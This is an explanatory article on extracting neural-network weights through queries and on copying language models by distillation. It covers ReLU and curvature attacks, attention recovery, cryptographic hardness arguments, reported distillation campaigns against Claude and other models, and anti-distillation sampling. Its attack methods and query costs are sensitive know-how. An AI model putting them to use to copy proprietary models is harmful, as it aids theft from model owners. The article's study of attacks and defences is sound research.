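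The complete attack worked on networks with four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. It recovered every neuron except those that were off for at least 99% of inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs, but these were random noise, so the percentages don't directly measure agreement on real digits. None of the networks had an always-on neuron, so the experiment didn't test the case the 2025 objection is based on.

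The table compares the attacks. The parameter counts and the last column follow from the network sizes. The two September rows are for the networks trained on digits.

| Target | Answer to each query | Parameters recovered | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | exact scores | 100,000 | 3 million | 30 |
| Chen and colleagues, layer 1 | label | 4,160 | 21 million | 5,000 |
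| Chen and colleagues, layer 2 | label | 4,160 | 1.8 billion | 440,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, part of layer 3 | label | 1,690 | 4.9 billion | 2.9 million |
| Ito and colleagues, four hidden layers | label | 13,500 | 5.3 billion | 390,000 |
| Ito and colleagues, six hidden layers | label | 14,100 | 106 billion | 7.5 million |

A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits. At 16 bits per parameter, the counting bound for the network with four hidden layers is about 65,000 queries, and the attack used 80,000 times as many. For the network with six hidden layers, the attack used about 1.6 million times the bound.

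Collecting bends took nearly all the queries, about 265,000 per bend. For each bend, the attacker has to measure two directions with 784 coordinates each. Every coordinate requires a separate search, in which each answer shows only which side of the boundary a point is on.

Adding two hidden layers increased the number of parameters by 4% and the number of queries 20-fold. The researchers chose to collect 20 times as many bends for the deeper network, so this may not be the minimum number of queries needed. Still, together with the results from Chen and colleagues, it suggests that deeper networks take much more work to recover, even when no neuron is always on.

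For these networks, extraction took far more compute than training. The owner trained each one for 30 passes through the data. If each pass covered all 60,000 MNIST training images, the network processed 1.8 million examples, and training took as much compute as 5.4 million forward passes. The queries alone then took about 1,000 times the training compute for four hidden layers and 20,000 times for six.

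### Feed-forward blocks in language models

Most of the weights in a typical language model are in its feed-forward blocks, which alternate with attention layers. Many current models use a gated linear unit (GLU) there instead of a plain ReLU layer. It multiplies two versions of the same input:

block output = W_o × (σ(W_g × x) ⊙ (W_u × x)).

Here x is the list of numbers entering the block, σ is a smooth function applied to each number, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. W_g is the gate matrix, W_u the value matrix and W_o the output matrix. The output has no sharp bends, so the ReLU attacks don't apply.

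Shi and Fu instead use the block's curvature, the rate at which its slopes change. They estimate it from the block's outputs at four nearby inputs for each pair of input coordinates. Each hidden unit adds a characteristic pattern to these measurements, which depends on its gate weights. By combining many measurements, the attack finds the direction of each unit's gate weights, but not their size or sign.

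The rest comes from comparing the answers at x and −x. In models that use the SiLU function,

σ(z) = z/2 + (z/2) × tanh(z/2).

When a unit multiplies this by its value branch, the first term gives a product that stays the same when x changes sign, and the second gives one that changes sign too. Half the difference between the answers for x and −x therefore isolates the second product. That product doesn't depend on the sign of the gate weights, so the attack can use it to fit their size and the other two matrices. Half the sum isolates the first product, which does depend on the sign, so the attack can then find the signs by solving a set of linear equations.

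The researchers tested this on blocks from Qwen3-0.6B, each with 1,024 inputs, 3,072 hidden units and 1,024 outputs. Measuring the full curvature over all the inputs would have taken 268 million calls. They started with 192 inputs and added the rest in steps, which reduced the total for three of the blocks to 28,487,176 calls each. They used more than a third of those calls to choose among slightly different versions of the result.

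They recovered the gate and value matrices, but only 128 of the 1,024 rows of the output matrix. The number of weights recovered is

2 × 3,072 × 1,024 + 128 × 3,072 = 6,684,672,

so the attack took about 4.3 calls per weight. This looks far more efficient than the ReLU attacks, but each call gave the attacker 128 numbers with 64 bits each. The bits observed per weight come to

4.26 × 128 × 64 ≈ 34,900.

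Each weight occupies 16 bits, so the attacker observed about 2,200 bits for every bit recovered.

The recovery wasn't exact, even with all this data. Across the six blocks tested, the typical error in the output was between 4 × 10^-8 and 9 × 10^-6, and 84% to 97% of the entries in each matrix were correct to within one step of the 16-bit format. The researchers had converted the weights to 64 bits and run the blocks at that precision.

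Servers normally compute in a lower-precision format, which makes the attack much less accurate. In a smaller test that ran one of the blocks in 16-bit arithmetic, the typical output error was 4.6%, and only 2.2% of the recovered weights matched exactly. The researchers didn't try using more queries to make up for the lost precision.

If an attacker could get this kind of access, running the block 28.5 million times would take about 5 × 10^14 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the whole model. This counts only the forward passes, not the attacker's own computing.

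But a customer of a text API can't choose the numbers that enter a block or see the numbers that leave it, because earlier layers compute the input from tokens and later layers transform the output before it reaches the customer. Shi and Fu say that nobody has solved the problem of working back from the model's final outputs to one block's responses, and they don't present their method as an attack on an API. This problem didn't affect the recovery of OpenAI's last layers, because no later layers transform their output.

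Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, used curvature to attack small image classifiers with an older kind of block, which has a smooth function but no gate. With one set of 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of the first matrix's rows. The average cosine similarity to the true directions was 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the smooth function (1 is a perfect match).

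They then kept these directions fixed and fitted the block's other parameters to answers from more queries. When the fitted block replaced the original, the classifier gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise made the attack less accurate, but taking larger steps between the queried inputs restored most of the accuracy.

This attack also needs direct access to the block. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that an attacker could get this access where a service runs different parts of a model separately, as in split inference. One set of queries contains 2d² + 1 queries, where d is the number of inputs to the block. For a language model of width 4,096, that would be about 34 million queries.

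### Attention with chosen inputs

Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* that very few queries are enough to recover a simple model with a single attention head. The model receives a list of vectors, each with d numbers, and returns one number. The unknowns are a d-by-d matrix W, which determines how much attention each vector gets, and a list v of d numbers, which determines what each vector contributes to the output.

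If d = 1, each vector is a single number, and so are W and v. The attacker first sends the number 1 alone. All the attention goes to it, so the output is v. Suppose v = 2.

The attacker then sends the list (2, 1). The head scores each number by multiplying it by W and by the last number in the list, which gives 2W and W. The softmax turns these scores into shares of attention, and the first share is

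s = 1/(1 + e^(−W)).

Averaging the two contributions, 4 and 2, with these shares as weights gives an output of 2 + 2s. If the API returns 3.5, then s = 0.75 and W = ln 3, or about 1.1.

For larger d, each query with two vectors gives one linear equation for the entries of W. The attacker needs d queries to find v and d² to find W, one per unknown. If the answers and the weights had the same precision, this would be the minimum number of queries under the counting bound.

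In real attention heads, W is the product of two thin matrices, so the number of queries falls from about d² to a multiple of rd, where r is the size of the head. With d = 4,096 and r = 128, d² is 17 million and rd is about 520,000. Bhattamishra and colleagues also proved that the method still works when the answers contain small errors, under some conditions on the size of the weights.

The proof doesn't extend to multiple attention heads, which real transformers use. With multiple heads, different weights can produce exactly the same outputs, so no number of queries can identify the original weights without further assumptions. A functionally equivalent copy may still be possible, but the attacker can't get one by simply repeating the single-head method for each head.

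The method also requires inputs that the attacker can set to any values and outputs that are real numbers. A text API offers neither, and a language model has many layers between most of its attention heads and the output.

### When the weights are determined but hard to find

Some functions can't be learned efficiently from queries. Bhattamishra and colleagues give the example of singletons, which return 1 for one input and 0 for all others. For n-bit inputs, n bits are enough to identify the function, but an attacker may need 2^n − 1 queries to find it. The network with a hidden patch, described at the start, is hard to recover for the same reason.

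Finding the weights can also take an infeasible amount of computation, even when a few answers may be enough to determine them, and more queries don't remove this difficulty. The standard example uses a pseudorandom function. Anyone with the function's secret key can compute it quickly, but without the key, no feasible computation can distinguish its outputs from random ones. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist and treat the cipher AES as a practical example.

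A fairly small ReLU network can compute AES. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, then

NOT x = 1 − x, and
x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1).

These two operations are enough to build any logic circuit. The designer can build the circuit for AES and store the 128 bits of the key as biases of 0 or 1.

Suppose the attacker knows everything about this network except the key. There are 2^128 possible keys. Each answer is 128 bits long, so a wrong key would match two answers by chance with a probability of about 2^-256, and two answers almost certainly determine the key. But trying every key would take up to 2^128 evaluations, or about 3 × 10^38, and no published attack on the full cipher is much faster. Even if each evaluation took only one FLOP, the search would take up to about 3 trillion times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

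Imitating the network would be no easier than finding its key. A truly random function's past answers carry no information about its next one, so an attacker who could predict the network's answers to new inputs better than by guessing could tell the network from a random function, and would have broken the cipher.

The argument depends on the inputs being 0 or 1. An attacker who could send fractions might push the neurons into intermediate states that expose the key. The designer would have to guard against this, but an API that accepts only tokens already does.

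If pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient method can extract every network. This result concerns the worst case, a network designed to be hard to extract, and doesn't settle whether trained models are hard to extract. Developers train a language model through many small changes to its weights that improve its predictions, and the trained model follows regular patterns in text instead of looking random. The successful attacks on small trained networks also show that training doesn't automatically make the weights infeasible to find.

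Training can still create obstacles, such as the neurons in deep networks that almost never switch off. Nobody has published an efficient method for extracting a full-size transformer through a text API, or a proof that no such method exists.

An owner could also add a keyed circuit, such as one that gives coded replies to a rare kind of prompt. This would make an exact copy infeasible, but a thief who wanted only the model's ordinary abilities could leave the circuit out.

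## Copying behaviour by distillation

In practice, companies that want to copy a language model through its API use distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the outputs of the original (the teacher). The student has its own weights and can have a different size and design, so the attacker never has to solve for the teacher's weights. The attacker instead uses ordinary training, whose compute is easy to estimate.

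### The cost of fitting a copy

A teacher with N parameters uses 2N FLOP to generate a token. Training a student of the same size on that token takes another 6N, for a total of 8N. Suppose the attacker collects as many tokens as the counting bound requires, bN/R, and trains on each of them once. The compute is

8N × bN/R = 8bN²/R FLOP.

The attacker's compute divided by the teacher's training compute, 6rN², is 4b/(3rR), four times the extraction ratio. For a compute-optimal model with 16-bit weights and one bit per token, the ratio is 1.07, so the attacker would use slightly more compute than the owner used for training.

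The counting bound is only a reference point here, because it gives the number of tokens needed to fix the weights, and a student doesn't have to match those. What matters is how many tokens of teacher output can replace the D tokens of ordinary text that the owner used. If the student needs D_S tokens, distillation takes less compute than training when

8N × D_S < 6N × D,

or when D_S is less than three-quarters of D. For a copy of Chinchilla, the teacher's output would have to reduce the training data from 1.4 trillion tokens to less than 1.05 trillion.

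The break-even point depends on how much compute the teacher uses for each token the student trains on. In the table, N is the student's size and the prompts are short. For a mixture-of-experts model, the relevant size is the number of active parameters.

| Arrangement | Teacher compute per token | Student compute per token | Distillation takes less compute if D_S is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, every teacher token visible | 2N | 6N | 75% of D |
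| Teacher ten times as large as the student | 20N | 6N | 23% of D |
| Same size, 24 hidden reasoning tokens per visible one | 50N | 6N | 11% of D |
| Answers that someone else has already collected | 0 | 6N | 100% of D |

The counting bound may understate the compute needed to distil an overtrained teacher. For Llama 3 8B, one pass over the outputs in that bound would take 1.1% of the original training compute, but the student would then have seen only 16 tokens per parameter, compared with the teacher's 1,875. To match the teacher, the student would have to learn as much from each token of teacher output as from about 117 tokens of ordinary text.

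Distillation also shifts most of the computing to the attacker. For a same-size copy, three-quarters of the compute goes into training the student, on hardware the attacker has to own or rent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues, in support of US export controls, that a company without advanced chips can't distill on a large scale either.

### When a teacher saves compute

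*Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Dan Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tests how much a teacher helps. The researchers trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They then fitted a formula for the student's loss:

L_S = L_T + m × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ.

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's size and D_S is the number of tokens in the distillation. The expression in brackets has the same form as the Chinchilla formula, with different constants, and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The multiplier m describes how hard the teacher is to imitate:

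m = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁).

L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are fitted constants. The formula predicted the results to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

A better teacher has a lower L_T but a higher m. As the teacher improves, the student improves at first, but eventually the rise in m outweighs the fall in L_T and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A thief with a small student may therefore do better by copying a weaker model than by copying the strongest one on the market.

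With the usual estimates of compute, the full cost of distillation is

6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T.

The first term covers training the student, the second running the teacher, and the third training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training under different assumptions about which terms to include.

If the teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training does with the same compute, but only up to a certain compute budget, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that budget, ordinary training does at least as well, because with enough data it finds the best model of the chosen size, while the teacher's errors usually limit a distilled student. If someone has to train the teacher just for one student, ordinary training is always the better use of compute.

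Theft belongs to the first case because the owner has already done the training counted in the third term, 6N_T D_T, and expects to recover its cost from many customers. The thief needs compute only to run the teacher and train the student, and a thief who buys saved conversations doesn't have to run the teacher. A company that already has a suitable model of its own is in the same position, which is why developers routinely distill their large models into smaller ones.

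A thief has less control over the teacher than the researchers had, though. When the researchers optimized the whole compute budget, including the teacher's training, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student, because a large one takes too much compute to run. A company selling access to its strongest model chose that model's size for other reasons, and the thief pays for every forward pass.

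### Learning from text alone

The students in these experiments were trained on the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, but most APIs now return only text. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%. A student trained on the full probabilities gets both numbers from one position. A student trained on text gets only one of the two words, and needs many similar positions to learn the proportions. On average, both kinds of training push the student in the same direction, but training on text is noisier. For a thief with a text-only API, distillation therefore probably stops being the better choice at a smaller budget than in these experiments, all else being equal.

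This also means that a same-size copy won't automatically need a quarter less data, because a token sampled from the teacher is no more precise a target than one written by a person. Any saving has to come from what the text contains. An attacker can ask for material that is scarce on the web, such as worked solutions, corrected code or long sequences of tool use. They can also concentrate on the skills the student lacks.

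*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a student trained on sampled outputs improves as the attacker collects more of them. It bounds the generalization gap, the difference between the student's average loss on the collected replies and its average loss on new ones. Under common assumptions, the bound shrinks as 1/√n for n independent replies. Recovering the last bits of each weight takes so much compute because of the same square-root scaling, but a distiller can stop much earlier. The bound doesn't predict how many replies a student needs to learn a particular skill.

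Diao and colleagues also distinguish between copying one skill, such as mathematical reasoning, and copying a model's general ability to follow instructions. Copying the general ability usually takes far more data because the prompts have to cover many subjects. They consider copying a single skill the more realistic threat to an API, and most of the campaigns Anthropic has described are of that kind.

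### The campaigns against Claude and other models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models in violation of its terms of service. By its count, MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The campaigns focused on reasoning, coding and tool use.

Later figures were much larger. In a letter to two US senators dated June 10, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, put Alibaba's count at over 151 million between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added. The September report describes activity by seven Chinese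 companies since February and gives totals for five, which add up to about 190 million exchanges.

OpenAI has made similar accusations since early 2025. In a letter of February 12, 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers had moved from collecting written-out reasoning to longer processes that also generate artificial data, clean it and train on preferences between answers. Google published its own account of distillation attempts in 2026, according to Anthropic. Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have agreed to share information about such attempts.

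The US government has supported these claims. In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, as The News International reported in *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese developers against American ones. The agencies named six companies that they said had taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024.

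The advisory is a poor guide to which models were trained on which others' outputs, although this doesn't refute its general accusation. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and can't have contributed to the original R1, released early that year. The agencies also state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic describes the campaigns it found, including Moonshot's, as aimed at its Opus models.

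The accused companies have said very little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't replied to Fox News when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* in February. In September, Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

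China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a common practice among AI companies everywhere, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a similar argument from Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of training on Claude conversations bought from data vendors.

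The charge of double standards has some basis. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a claim in the South China Morning Post that the American company Thinking Machines generated some early training data for its Inkling model with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But the fact that many companies distill other companies' models doesn't disprove the reported campaigns. Those who replied mostly dispute whether the practice is wrong, and none of them offers different figures. The figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute, and no outsider has published a check of them.

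### How many weights the exchanges could fix

Anthropic hasn't disclosed Claude's size or the average length of these exchanges. A stand-in model with 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits each would have 1.6 × 10^13 bits of weights. If each exchange had 1,000 to 10,000 visible output tokens, the 16 million exchanges reported in February would contain 16 billion to 160 billion tokens. At one bit per token, that is 100 to 1,000 times too few to determine the stand-in's weights.

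The table applies the same assumptions to the individual campaigns. All but the first row come from Anthropic's September report.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Visible tokens | 16-bit weights that many bits could fix | Shortfall for 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February | 16 million | 16–160 billion | 1–10 billion | 100–1,000 times |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 0.4–4 billion | 25–250 million | 4,000–40,000 times |
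| Zhipu (Z.ai), 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 3.4–34 billion | 0.2–2 billion | 470–4,700 times |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 12–121 billion | 0.8–8 billion | 130–1,300 times |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 23–230 billion | 1.4–14 billion | 70–700 times |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 0.15–1.5 trillion | 9–94 billion | 11–110 times |

In the largest case, Alibaba's, the number of exchanges alone doesn't quite rule out weight extraction. At 10,000 tokens per exchange and 17 bits per token, the exchanges could carry 2.6 × 10^13 bits, more than the trillion-parameter model contains. But sampled text would give far fewer bits, and no known method could turn the exchanges into weights. The exchanges also came from at least two models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, whose weights an attacker would have to recover separately.

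A change of model is much less of a problem for a distiller than for someone recovering weights, because a student model can train on answers from both versions. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller can also use conversations that other people started, while the known methods for recovering weights depend on carefully chosen inputs.

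### How much capability transfers

These campaigns could supply only a small part of the data for training a large model from scratch. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the company in February would add 0.02% to 0.2%. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would equal 0.4% to 4% of the 36 trillion tokens it used for Qwen3, an earlier model. The student has to learn most of its language and general knowledge from other data, and its developer still has to pay for that training.

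A campaign of this size can greatly affect the later stages of training, which use far fewer examples. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude are more than twice the 5.3 million attempts at problems DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. An answer from a stronger model can also contain a complete solution to imitate, not just a score. If the student model has already learned the necessary facts and methods, it may need only a small change to its weights to use them better, as the 13-parameter experiment with Qwen2.5 showed for school mathematics.

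At $20 per million output tokens, the February exchanges would have cost $320,000 to $3.2 million, not counting prompts or hidden reasoning. The right comparison is with the cost of developing the same skills in an existing model, rather than the much higher cost of training a frontier model. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, made a similar point when he told Fox News that distillation mainly copies the result of reinforcement learning.

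The number of exchanges is an imperfect measure of how much a student could learn from them. Anthropic found that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme to guide reinforcement learning, and a grade contains much less text than a worked solution. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu and found that most of them cleaned up text Zhipu had already collected, which improves old examples without adding new ones.

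There is little direct evidence of the gains. Klein called them "meaningful" and "substantial", but said Anthropic couldn't measure precisely how much the three companies had improved their models. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that its own research had found "significant uplift" in reasoning, coding and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic published no figures with these claims, so outsiders can't tell how large the gains were or how they depended on the student model.

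The federal agencies go further and call distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained from other companies' models. Adding the price of the tokens would change that figure very little, since 10 billion tokens at $20 per million cost $200,000. The omission is serious only if DeepSeek's figure should include what other companies spent to develop the abilities it copied. The number and price of the tokens do not show how well DeepSeek's models would have performed without them.

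Published experiments on distillation have had mixed results. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws*, developers of the Gemma, Minitron and AFM model families got better models by using distillation in pre-training, while another group reported in 2024 that distillation gave worse models than ordinary training. The capacity gap and the limit on useful budgets could explain some of the difference, because the same method can help or hurt depending on the student, the teacher and the amount of data. These results concern pre-training with access to the teacher's probabilities, so they are weak evidence of how much a finished model gains from training on a few million selected answers.

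### Anti-distillation sampling

Providers can alter their outputs to make them less useful for training, but this makes the service worse for honest customers. They can also add a watermark, a statistical pattern that survives in the student and helps prove where its training data came from, but this doesn't prevent the copying. Anthropic now has Claude summarize its reasoning instead of showing it in full, so the student gets fewer of the intermediate steps.

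In May 2026, Diao and colleagues proposed another method, which changes only the random numbers used to sample each answer and doesn't affect the answer's quality. The prompt and these random numbers together determine a model's reply. Normally the server draws new random numbers for every request. In this method, it computes them from the meaning of the prompt and the number of times that account has already asked something similar. A customer with one account still gets different, properly random answers each time. But if 50 accounts each ask a similar question for the first time, the server uses the same random numbers for all of them, so their answers tend to be similar.

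The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version without prompts, where every request returns a sample from the same distribution. With ordinary sampling, a distiller that makes T requests from each of K accounts gets KT independent outputs. With shared random numbers, every account gets the same output for its first request, the same output for its second, and so on, which leaves only T independent outputs. The bound on the generalization gap therefore shrinks as 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts and 1,000 requests from each, the distiller pays for 50,000 outputs but gets only 1,000 independent ones, and the bound is about seven times as large.

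In this simplified case, the method raises the cost per useful output by a factor of K for a distiller who keeps using all the accounts. A distiller who made all 50,000 requests from a single account would still get 50,000 independent outputs at the normal price, but would need either 50 times as long at the same rate per account or a rate so high that the provider would probably notice. So the method mainly slows a distiller down, which matters because a new model can make the old one much less valuable within months.

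With real prompts, the effect depends on how varied they are. Most answers will share their random numbers with others if the accounts ask many versions of the same few questions, but fewer will if the prompts cover a wide range of subjects. The method also has no effect when the model always picks its most likely token, because that involves no random numbers.

Diao and colleagues tested the method on image generation, mathematics and programming. In the image experiment, they spread the requests over 50 accounts. For mathematics and programming, the teacher was a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, and the students were three open models with 7 or 8 billion. The students performed worse on standard tests in both subjects when the teacher used shared random numbers, while the answers to any single account kept their original distribution. These students were far smaller than the models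 in the reported campaigns. The experiments also don't establish how much the method would slow a company that already has a strong model and trains it on long, varied conversations.
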